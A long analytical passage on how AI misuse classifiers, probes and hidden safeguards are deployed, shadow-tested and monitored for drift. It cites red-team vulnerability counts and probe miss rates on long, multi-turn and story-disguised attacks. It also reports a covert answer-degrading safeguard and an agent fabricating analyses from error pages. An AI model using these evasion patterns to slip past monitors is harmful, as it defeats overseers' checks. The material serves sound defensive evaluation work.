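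The hidden safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and capabilities. Anthropic later revised the card, but Willison (2026) had quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the launch. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines or the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without notifying users. Its methods would include modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

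Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing this ban through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a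 former Anthropic employee, suggested researchers applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

Anthropic backed down within about a day, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a request until the notice goes away, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

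The explanation makes sense, but nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about false positives while the safeguard was hidden. A researcher who received a poor answer about training code could not tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or the trigger had fired. Neyshabur's worry about medical researchers was equally hard to confirm or dismiss. With a visible fallback, users can report wrong firings, as Anthropic asks them to. They can also count fallbacks in their own logs and compare the result with the published figure.

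The added visibility gave Anthropic better information about false positives but almost none about missed cases, because a team building a competing model won't report that it got a good answer.

The 0.03% figure was also an estimate, published at launch. If it was right, a working trigger would have fired about 300 times per million requests, often enough for an operator to notice within hours if it stopped working. But fewer than one organisation in a thousand accounted for most of those firings. The requests are therefore far from independent, and the count could fall sharply just because one large customer sent less traffic over a holiday.

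### Sessions, requests and benchmark tasks

It is tempting to conclude that Fable 5's visible classifiers fired more than 150 times as often as the hidden safeguard, since 5% is about 167 times 0.03%. But the first number is a share of sessions and the second a share of traffic. Take 100 invented sessions of 20 requests each. In five of them a classifier fires on the fifth request, and Opus 4.8 answers that request and all the later ones:

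| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Requests on which the trigger fired | 5 of 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Responses written by Opus 4.8 | 80 of 2,000 | 4% |

All three are reasonable measures of how often the safeguard acts, but they differ by a factor of up to 20. Only the second is a firing rate in the sense used here.

The third row reflects the product's design, in which a conversation that has fallen back stays with the fallback model. Bricken and colleagues point out that in the API these later responses carry no fallback marker, because the request goes straight to Opus 4.8. They recommend using the `usage.iterations` field, which lists the models that handled the turn. Counting markers gives roughly the number of firings, while `usage.iterations` gives the number of responses that Opus 4.8 wrote. Grouping results by the requested model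 wrongly attributes those responses to Fable 5.

The mix of traffic matters at least as much as the unit. Several organisations ran Fable 5 on standard tests shortly before or after the launch, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gathers their results:

| Test | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
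| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates come from the same product that Anthropic expected to fall back in under 5% of live sessions, but the tests contain many more science and security questions than ordinary users ask. A long agent task also gives the classifiers many chances to fire, so a rate per task will be higher than a rate per request. The results show the classifiers worked on those topics at the time, but can't show how often the classifiers should fire on live traffic.

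Vals AI's scores are another example of a total that doesn't show a large effect in one segment. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Other companies have published less. OpenAI predicted that its safeguard for moving high-risk cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 would affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no number. It said it was still checking whole accounts in many cases and planned to move mostly to checking single requests. Under an account-level check, one suspicious exchange may reroute a developer's entire day of harmless work, so even a few flagged accounts can produce many rerouted requests.

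One developer seems to have run into this. In *Ask HN* (2026), a February post on the forum Hacker News, a paying Codex user described the service becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and learned from the log, rather than from a notice, that GPT-5.2 had answered. The rerouting came back later, although the user had by then verified their identity with OpenAI, a step that is supposed to restore access. This is one person's account and the cause remains unconfirmed, but the log entry does show which model answered. OpenAI also acknowledged on its page that harmless work might occasionally get flagged and that notices had not yet reached every version of the product.

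### The Constitutional Classifiers rates

The most detailed published rates come from Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples that a model writes using a "constitution", a set of rules for what is permitted and forbidden. Sharma and colleagues tested a version aimed at chemical weapons on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of only 19 conversations. A similar system with another constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, more than four times as high, so the rate for even a single method depends on the rules used in training.

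Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without letting it act on what it found. Its refusal rate was 0.05% of queries, about a third lower than the 0.073% they report in production for a system of the older design, which has separate classifiers for input and output. They also compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of 87%, but the earlier figure is the increase in refused conversations over a model without classifiers, so the two aren't directly comparable.

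| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

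Here too, the firing rate depends on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the first refused 0.073% and the second, the single classifier, refused 0.038%. An operator who had used the WildChat rate to predict the single classifier's firings would have expected more than two and a half times the actual number, and might have concluded that a working trigger was partly broken.

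The last three columns come from red-teaming, in which hired testers try to get past the safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The older design refused the most live traffic and had the highest vulnerability rate, while the probe system refused more than the two systems above it in the table and had the lowest vulnerability rate. We can therefore infer little from a higher firing rate about how well a safeguard stops attacks. The ranking is also uncertain because the counts are so small. At the two-classifier system's vulnerability rate, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the 198,000 attempts on the probe system. They found one, and the difference could easily be luck.

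Neither paper reports recall on live traffic. The red-teaming results are the closest substitute, but they describe paid testers trying to get answers to eight chosen questions. Sharma and colleagues also report blocking 95% of jailbreak attempts, but they constructed those attempts for the purpose. To measure recall on live traffic, someone would have to find the true cases among the requests the classifiers let through.

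The published firing rates can't fill this gap. If one request in a million is a true case, catching all of them rather than none raises the firing rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, and Anthropic's most precise figures are given to only three decimal places.

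## Shadow deployment: running the trigger without its action

Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% in shadow mode, where the trigger processes live traffic and records its decisions, but the system doesn't carry out the action. In enforcing mode, the system does carry it out. Operators mostly use shadow mode to avoid annoying users with an untested trigger. They can also use it to estimate λ, the expected number of firings, before anyone relies on the trigger.

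### How a shadow run works

1. The operator chooses the traffic, either all eligible requests or a random sample, and sends a copy of each request to the new trigger. If the detector reads responses, it gets copies of those too.
2. The detector scores the copy, and the software compares the score with the threshold.
3. The log records the decision and the action that would have followed. The user gets the same response as before.
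4. The operator compares these decisions with what the existing system did.
5. People label a sample of the firings as correct or false.
6. The operator checks the results against criteria, ideally ones written down beforehand, and then enforces the trigger, changes it or drops it.

Probes complicate the first step because they read hidden states that exist only while the live model is computing. Either the probe runs alongside that model, or the whole model has to run a second time on the copy.

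The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests and before a "canary" deployment, in which the new system acts on a small share of the traffic. Unlike shadow mode, A/B testing sends some users through the new system.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine at Uber. The guardrail keeps the company's customer-facing agents to their intended jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant, for instance, doesn't give medical advice. The team first runs a new version of the rules in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, alongside the current version, and studies the requests on which the two disagree. If the new version passes, the team enforces it in a limited rollout before it fully replaces the old one. Each stage uses the same frozen copy of the rules, so the team enforces exactly what it tested.

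The new version may be right when it disagrees with the old one, and both may be wrong even when they agree. Pal and colleagues therefore use a stronger model to judge interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guardrail differ and check a sample of those where they agree. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production, which would mean a recall above 98%. In an offline test, the same underlying model let through 15% of adversarial requests, so the requests that should be blocked in production are probably easier to catch, such as off-topic questions.

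### Firing rates, false positives and cost

The shadow log gives the firing rate directly, but not the false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the Cunningham paper, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper reports it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, and doesn't mention anyone labelling them. If true cases are as rare as one in a million, the firing rate and the false-positive rate are practically the same. If a fifth of the flags were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. The firing rate is therefore close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but an operator who needs the exact figure has to have people read the flagged requests.

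Shadow mode can also be used to measure how much computing power a trigger needs. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe uses almost none. Nearly all of it goes to the larger classifier that examines escalated exchanges, so the total depends on how much live traffic the probe escalates. At the observed escalation rate of 5.5%, the system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of their single classifier that reads prompt and response together. If live users had sent twice as many suspicious-looking requests, it would have needed about twice as much.

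But a shadow run can hide timeouts. A detector that works on copies of requests has no deadline, whereas in enforcing mode a user is waiting. Uber wants 90% of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. On a single accelerator, the model met this target at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% of calls took longer than 100 milliseconds. If the software fails open at that limit, some requests that the trigger evaluated in shadow mode will pass unchecked in enforcing mode. It is safer to give the shadow trigger the same deadline as the real one.

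### Alerts that ran silently in an emergency department

Shadow mode has produced a usable λ outside AI. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (Tan, Durbin et al., 2020) describes three alerts at NYU Langone Health that tell emergency staff when a patient may benefit from palliative care. One looks for an advance care planning document, another for an earlier discharge to a hospice, and the third for signs of serious illness, such as very low albumin. In September 2018 the alerts ran silently for four weeks at three sites. They fired 844 times in about 9,000 patient encounters, or 9%.

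That is about 30 firings a day, so a working system would fire about five times in four hours of average traffic. If it didn't fire at all for that long after launch, that would be reason to page an engineer.

The total is less useful for a single alert. In the four weeks after launch, the hospice alert accounted for only 35 of the three alerts' 530 firings, so an operator should expect five firings from it to take about four days. The 530 is also 37% below the silent count. Tan and colleagues don't explain the drop. They changed the alerts soon after launch and may have counted differently, but a λ estimated from a shadow run still needs a margin.

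The team did not learn from the silent run how staff would react to the alerts. In a usability test before launch, ten doctors and nurses had rated the tool 92.5 out of 100 on average. Once the alerts began interrupting their work, staff typed complaints such as "alarm fatigue is dangerous" into the box for explaining an override. The team delayed two of the alerts from 60 to 90 minutes after a patient's arrival and removed the two criteria that most often triggered the serious-illness alert. It eventually suspended that alert, which had produced 368 of the 530 firings.

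Users of a language model react too, which changes how often the trigger fires. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request five times and set off the trigger each time, or may give up and leave. Attackers also learn from refusals, which they don't get in shadow mode. The firing rate can therefore rise or fall once the action goes live. The hospital's base rate was far higher than is normal for a misuse trigger, so a misuse trigger may not fire at all in four weeks of shadow mode.

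### Missed cases need a separate test

Shadow mode cannot measure recall unless somebody labels the traffic. Anthropic used separate data to measure false positives and misses for a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its coding tool, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions. To measure misses, the company collected 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the collection includes only actions that somebody noticed.

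The classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An operator who watched only unlabelled traffic would have seen the 95% drop in false positives but not the rise in misses, which the separate test revealed.

### A trigger that passed shadow mode without firing

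*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, describes in unusual detail how one trigger moved from shadow mode to enforcing mode. The trigger is part of an AI agent that Wu runs to produce daily digests and analyses. Claude helped build the trigger and drafted the paper, so Wu and Claude were reporting on a trigger they had built and judged themselves.

The trigger, which Wu calls an observer, looks for internal errors that the agent has turned into fluent, false text. In one earlier incident, the agent turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The observer has two layers. The first consists of five fixed rules, each based on a past incident:

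- error codes or status messages inside text meant for the user
- weak sources, such as blogs, presented with words like "proven"
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two unrelated things are essentially the same, without an evidence label
- repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them

When a rule fires, a language model judges the text. It must quote its evidence word for word, and the software discards any quotation it can't find in the text. If no evidence remains, the verdict becomes "clean". In shadow mode, verdicts appear in a separate part of a daily report. In enforcing mode, they also affect the day's quality score and can page a person.

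Wu tested the rules offline on 14 texts. They caught all six that contained known patterns, raised no false alarms on four harmless ones, and missed all four that contained new patterns, such as an invented conference acceptance. The samples are tiny, so missing all four is compatible with a recall as high as 53% on new patterns. The six texts they caught came from the incidents that had inspired the rules. The test did not include the judge. Wu intends the judge to help with new patterns, but by default it runs only after a rule has fired, so a pattern that no rule matches never reaches it.

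For each of the six known cases, Wu also disabled the one rule that should catch it and reran the test. All six texts then passed as clean, which proves that each catch depended on its rule. Wu had good reason to check this, because 67 of the system's other automatic checks had been executing empty strings for months.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu fixed three conditions for enforcing the trigger:

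1. No unfixed false positive that would keep recurring.
2. At least one confirmed true case, or else a period with no firings at all.
3. Almost no calls to the judge on quiet days.

A second document set out how to analyse the enforcing period. It specified which log field decides whether a day counts, how to classify each firing, and that any failure a person found first counts as a miss. It also committed Wu to reporting a quiet period as an absence of evidence. According to the paper's abstract, this document was frozen before the enforcing period began, but the paper later dates it to 31 July, five days after the first enforcing day. The delay probably made no difference, because nothing fired.

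| Dates in 2026 | Mode | Days in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Shadow, first production runs | 1 | One systematic false positive |
| 30 June to 25 July | Shadow | 26 | No firings |
| 26 July | Enforcing, but excluded because the log lacked the mode field | 1 | No firings |
| 27 July to 7 August | Enforcing | 12 | No firings |
| After 9 August, up to 5 October | Enforcing | 56 | No firings |

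The shadow phase proved useful almost immediately by exposing the false positive. The rule against repeated filler fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources share, and would have done so every day. Wu fixed it within hours by making the rule ignore repetition when there is too little descriptive text. The 26 clean days all came after this fix.

The trigger never fired during the 12 enforcing days, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Wu reports it as undefined, while acknowledging the temptation to call it 100% because there were no false positives. The lack of firings supports only the claim that enforcing the trigger caused no flood of false alarms and no extra cost.

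### Faults that made enforcement empty

Shadow mode tests the chain up to the threshold comparison, but not the action that follows. Two of the faults Wu found were in this untested part.

The first was a disconnected mode switch. A setting in an environment file was supposed to set the observer's mode, but the script that started the observer never loaded the file. The observer therefore defaulted to shadow mode, and changing the setting to "on" would have had no effect. Wu found this by checking the connection before changing the setting.

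The other fault appeared on the first enforcing day. The observer added its verdicts to the list of anomalies only after the software had built the prompt for the daily score. The report was labeled as if verdicts affected the score, but the scores were identical to those in shadow mode. A code audit found the problem within a day. The firing log could not have revealed either fault, because when the observer issues no verdicts, the scores are the same whether or not the software uses verdicts.

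Wu lists eight further failures of the observer during the study:

| What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It looked for the list of jobs in the wrong place | It scanned three disabled jobs for five days while logging success |
| It sampled only the first 2,000 characters of a text | It reported an intact text as cut off |
| It saved the results of preview runs | Trial scores entered the production record |
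| Its own tests ran on the production machine without isolation | They added about three invented failures a day to the score history for two months |
| It attached the judge's confidence to the wrong verdict | 90% confidence that a text was clean appeared as 90% confidence that it was bad |
| It discarded the error when it couldn't save a report | It would have recorded "ok" on a day without a report |
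| It ignored the dates on which a duplicate filter went live and received a repair | It twice reported the working filter as broken |
| It used an outdated list of failure codes | It would have recorded a day of total failure as free of anomalies |

The observer caught none of the ten faults in ordinary operation. People found them by auditing the code, tracing the data or reading the observer's reports sceptically. The two false reports about the duplicate filter date from 6 and 9 July, during the 26 clean days, so "clean" evidently refers only to the five rules, not to everything the observer checked.

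### Should a silent trigger be promoted?

Wu enforced the trigger under the second half of condition 2, which is met by a period with no firings. The argument is that a detector that doesn't fire adds no noise, and a single setting can reverse the decision. Waiting indefinitely for a true case is also a bias, and useful safeguards in this system had previously stayed in shadow mode because people were too cautious.

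This is a fair argument about noise. After 26 silent days, the trigger could still raise false alarms on up to 11% of days, or about three a month, but one person can tolerate that. On a large service, with millions of requests in the shadow period, the rule of three would give a much tighter limit.

But a dead trigger would pass all three conditions, because it produces no false positives, its shadow period is always clean, and it never calls the judge. Wu concedes that the live evidence can't distinguish "nothing to catch" from "cannot catch", and relies on the offline tests to separate the two for known patterns. Those tests ran on stored texts, however, so they couldn't show whether the deployed observer was reading the right ones. On 28 September an audit found that whenever a source ran more than once a day, the observer read only the last section from that day. The fault had been there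 since the beginning, so some of the text behind the clean record never reached the rules.

The best live evidence that the trigger could fire is the false positive of 29 June, when one of the five rules fired on production text. Wu then changed that rule, and the paper records no live firing of the other four.

Wu's earlier incident collection gives a rough λ for judging the silence. From April to June 2026, it contains three failures clearly within the observer's reach and five partly within it. If failures had continued at that pace and the observer had caught them all, it would have fired once or twice during the 26 shadow days. A working trigger would have had a 10% to 42% chance of staying silent for those days, so the clean shadow period meant very little. Over all 94 clean days in the log, it would have fired three to eight times and had a less than 5% chance of staying silent, so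 either failures had become much rarer or the observer was missing them.

There is some evidence for both. Wu points out that the earlier incidents had led to new defences, which probably made such failures rarer. But on 18 August, while reading a nightly digest, Wu noticed that it contained an invented credibility label and had promoted a social-media source to a more trusted category. The observer was meant to catch this kind of failure, but none of its five rules could detect it. So from that date, at least, the zero did not mean that there was nothing to catch. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

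Promoting a dead trigger does little direct harm, since it does nothing in either mode, but people may stop doing the work they think it has taken over. Wu says the observer relieves a person of rechecking the known patterns every week, so if the observer were dead, nobody would be checking them.

A clean shadow period is therefore good enough evidence that a trigger won't bother people, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the trigger works. To check that it works, the operator should send a known true case through the live path and confirm that the action follows. The case also has to be realistic. Another alert in Wu's system was supposed to report that the language model was completely unavailable, but it searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert could not fire, but its unit test always passed because the test supplied the phrase itself.

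## Watching scores and firing rates for change over time

A shadow run shows how a trigger behaves over a few weeks. After that, the operator updates the model, users change what they ask, and engineers alter the software between the two, so somebody has to keep comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour. The firing rate is the easiest measure to compare, but the detector's scores are usually better because every evaluated request has one, while a strict trigger fires on almost none.

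### Why scores show more than firings

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the trigger fires above 4. It then fires on about 32 of every million harmless requests. If a change to the model lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the firing rate drops to 3.4 per million.

On a service with 100,000 requests a day, the average falls from 3.2 firings a day to 0.34. A day without firings used to happen about once in 24 days and now happens on seven days out of ten, so the operator can't conclude much from one such day. A full week gives better evidence, because the operator would expect 22 firings and get two or three. The trigger also misses more true cases. If their scores averaged 5 before the change, with the same spread, recall has fallen from 84% to 69%.

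With a stricter threshold of 5, the trigger would have fired on a harmless request about once every 35 days when it was working, so it would have to go more than three months without firing before the drop was significant at the usual 5% level. But the scores have still shifted by the same half a standard deviation, and 10,000 scores from before the change and 10,000 from after it are enough to detect that, whatever the trigger's threshold.

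### Two measures of score drift

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of scores, say from last month and from today. For every possible score x, it takes the share of each sample at or below x, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 if the samples have the same distribution of scores and 1 if they don't overlap. When two samples of n independent scores come from the same distribution, D exceeds 1.36·√(2/n) only 5% of the time. For samples of 10,000, this critical value is about 0.02. In the example D is about 0.20, ten times as large.

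The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether this year's applicants resemble earlier ones. It divides the scores into bins, usually ten, that each hold a tenth of the old sample. If eᵢ is the share of old scores in bin i and aᵢ the share of new ones, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 is no cause for concern and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The half-deviation shift gives 0.24, so a dashboard with these limits would label it moderate, even though the trigger now fires nearly 90% less often. PSI measures change across the whole range of scores, which is what lenders care about, but a trigger depends on the far end of that range.

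The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the opposite problem on a large service, because its critical value shrinks as the samples grow. With a million scores in each sample, it raises an alarm at a shift of 0.005 standard deviations, which changes the firing rate in the example by about 2%. Real traffic differs by more than that between a Tuesday and a Sunday. Similar requests from one account also make chance differences larger than the formula allows for. It makes more sense to decide how large a change in the firing rate would matter and set the alarm at the shift that would cause it.

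Neither measure can reveal a wrong threshold. If an engineer copies a threshold from another model, the trigger stops firing but the scores don't change. But a detector stuck on one value is easy to catch, because D is then at least 0.5.

### Control charts

If an operator has only firing counts, the standard tool is a control chart, which comes from factory quality control. It plots the count for each day, week or month around the long-run average, with limits that a stable process should rarely cross. The version for counts of rare, independent events is called a c-chart. The standard deviation of such counts is √c, where c is the average count, so limits three standard deviations from the average lie at c ± 3√c.

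In the example, the trigger fires about 22 times in a normal week, so the limits are 8 and 36. The count for the first full week after the shift would be far below 8. A daily chart can't detect this drop because its lower limit is 3.2 − 5.3, which is negative, and a count can't be negative. Whenever the average is under nine per period, even a count of zero is within the limits, so the operator needs a longer period.

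A c-chart also assumes that traffic stays roughly constant. On a growing service, the operator should instead plot firings per evaluated request, taking the number of evaluated requests from the log.

### Four broken alerts in one hospital

The most detailed field test of these charts comes from outside AI. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examines five years of firing histories for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. The alerts are written rules that warn doctors and nurses, for example when a patient lacks a recommended drug. Wright and colleagues had described four broken alerts in another hospital's home-grown system, and Kassakian's team wanted to know whether the same thing happens in commercial software.

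The histories covered 8,300 alert-months, counting each alert once for every month it was active. One researcher looked at a plot of each alert's firings and picked out 21 with unexpected changes. A second expert, who didn't know these verdicts, classified a sample of ten plots the same way. The team then searched edit records and work logs and questioned the people responsible. Eight of the 21 changes had innocent explanations, and four were malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had noticed. The team could not explain the other nine, partly because the record system overwrites the old version of a rule when somebody edits it.

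| Alert | Change in firings | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order for enoxaparin, a blood thinner, outside the required order set | From 60–100 a month to under 10 | Routine maintenance replaced the drug record that the alert looked for |
| Flu vaccination still outstanding at discharge | None in two flu seasons | Nobody switched the alert back on while the analyst who usually did so was on leave |
| No recent height measurement in a cancer clinic | To zero after March 2014 | The clinic's department entry was no longer active |
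| Heart disease without an anti-platelet drug | From about 200 a month to at least twice that | An edit that should have reduced firings, for reasons nobody could establish |

A search for alerts that had stopped firing would clearly have found only the height alert, because the flu alert is silent every summer by design and the heart disease alert started firing more often.

The enoxaparin alert is the most instructive case because it kept firing occasionally after its rule went out of date. The hospital's medication list had a dummy record for the drug, and choosing it set off the alert, which sent the doctor to the order set. In July 2015 a new list replaced the dummy with the real record, which the alert's rule didn't include. Firing dropped but didn't stop, because a few doctors had saved the dummy among their favourites. Kassakian and colleagues date the drop to May 2015, two months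 before its supposed cause, and don't explain the difference. Anyone checking whether the alert could still fire would have concluded that it was fine. A misuse trigger could fail in the same way if it lost its connection to the main service but stayed attached to an old route that a few customers still use.

A monthly chart with an average of 80 has a lower limit of about 53, so a count under 10 is an obvious alarm. Kassakian and colleagues ran such charts on 154 of the alerts, since the rest had no stable past to compare with, and flagged an alert if it broke any of four rules:

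- one point more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the average
- six or more points steadily rising or falling

The charts flagged 18 of the 19 visual anomalies among these alerts, a sensitivity of 95%. Fourteen of the 18 broke the rule about eight consecutive points, so looking only for single extreme counts would have missed most of them. The charts also flagged 44 alerts whose plots had looked normal, so 18 of the 62 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 29%.

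Both percentages measure agreement with a person looking at plots, not how well the charts find faults. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts (5%) had a confirmed malfunction, and the figure would rise only to 18% even if all eight unexplained ones among them were faulty. Nobody investigated the other 44, some of which may also have been broken. Both methods would have missed a fault that left the plot looking normal.

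The height alert stayed at zero for more than a year, which should have broken the rule about eight consecutive points, but Kassakian and colleagues list it only under the rule for single extreme points. Perhaps their query returned only months with at least one firing, so the months with none were missing from the chart. They don't say, but this is an easy mistake to make when the data come from a table of firings, so an operator should explicitly fill in zeros for the missing months.

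The study also gives a rough starting value for d, the probability that a trigger is dead, in the Bayesian formula above. It found four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months, so an alert that worked a year ago has about a 0.6% chance of having broken since, or 1.9% if all nine unexplained changes were also faults. A trigger that reads hidden states probably breaks more often, because the model underneath it changes every few months.

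### Can a list of the busiest alerts reveal a silent one?

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened a much larger set of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, with the different aim of reducing pointless interruptions. In the first half of 2023, the clinic's hospitals recorded 51 million alert events from about 3,125 alerts, roughly 1,500 of which interrupted the user. The team selected the interruptions that users had overridden, ranked the alerts by number of events and showed the top ones to a panel of over thirty experts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

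Three of the eleven had risen sharply. One of these warns staff that a patient isn't under the right isolation precautions, and it jumped in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The technical reviewers found no error in its logic.

Al Wahsh and colleagues don't discuss alerts that never fire, but their method would almost certainly miss them. An alert that never fires has no overrides, so it can't appear in a ranking of overrides. It wouldn't be among the 3,125 alerts either, because those were counted from recorded events. The team did look for large changes in either direction, so it could have noticed a sharp drop in an alert that still had enough overrides to reach the top of the ranking.

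Many dashboards for language models probably rank triggers the same way. Starting from a complete list of installed triggers instead of from recorded firings fixes this.

### Inputs that broke the Gemini probes

For language models, the clearest evidence on changing inputs comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested probes for cyberattack requests on several kinds of prompt. They built the long prompts by combining a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, they put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

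| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected new design | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
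| New design with 20 heads that takes maximums | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token, and a 500-token request makes up only about 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but when trained only on short prompts, it still missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts as well solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

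The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduced misses on long attacks to 3.0% without training on long prompts. But the maximum can rise but never fall as a prompt gets longer, so designs of this type risk firing on harmless long prompts, and one variant fired on 82% of them.

The new architecture solved the length problem but few others. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that built up over several turns. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, hardly better than the older attention probe. Kramár and colleagues built these test sets, so the figures aren't error rates on Gemini's live traffic.

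The attention probe's results on long prompts are the most worrying for an operator. The probe produced no false positives on them but caught only one attack in eight, so it would look like a very precise trigger in a firing log. If customers gradually began to paste in entire codebases, its recall would fall without any change to the model or the probe. Long prompts may also be too small a share of traffic to affect the overall score distribution, so it helps to compare scores within bands of prompt length.

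### How steering gates respond to different subjects

A steering gate's firing rate can also change because the traffic changes. Kwon and colleagues tested three gating signals on maths questions and harmful prompts that they had not used to build the gates. The CAST gate fired on many of the maths questions, so its firing rate depends heavily on how much maths is in the traffic. If students returning in September raised the share of maths from 2% to 6%, the firing rate could nearly triple without any change to the gate.

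Kwon and colleagues also moved the threshold of their own gate, which averages the similarity to a refusal direction over all layers. Raising a threshold by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.1, so the results show what score drift would do to a fixed threshold:

| Downward shift in scores | Recall, Llama 3.1 | Recall, Qwen2.5 | Share of firings that were correct, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
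| None | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 0.674 | 0.593 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.010 | 1.000 |

A shift of 0.2 reduces the Llama gate's recall by about a quarter and leaves the Qwen gate with almost none, so a drift limit that suits one model may be far too loose for another. The last column is misleading because anyone who reviewed only the requests where the Qwen gate fired would see its accuracy rise to 100% as it stopped working.

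Earlier conversation affected the gate much less. When Kwon and colleagues put a harmless exchange on the same topic before each harmful prompt, the gate fired on 89.5% of the prompts, down from 93.0%. This was a mild test, though, because the conversations had only two turns.

### Updating the model under a fixed probe

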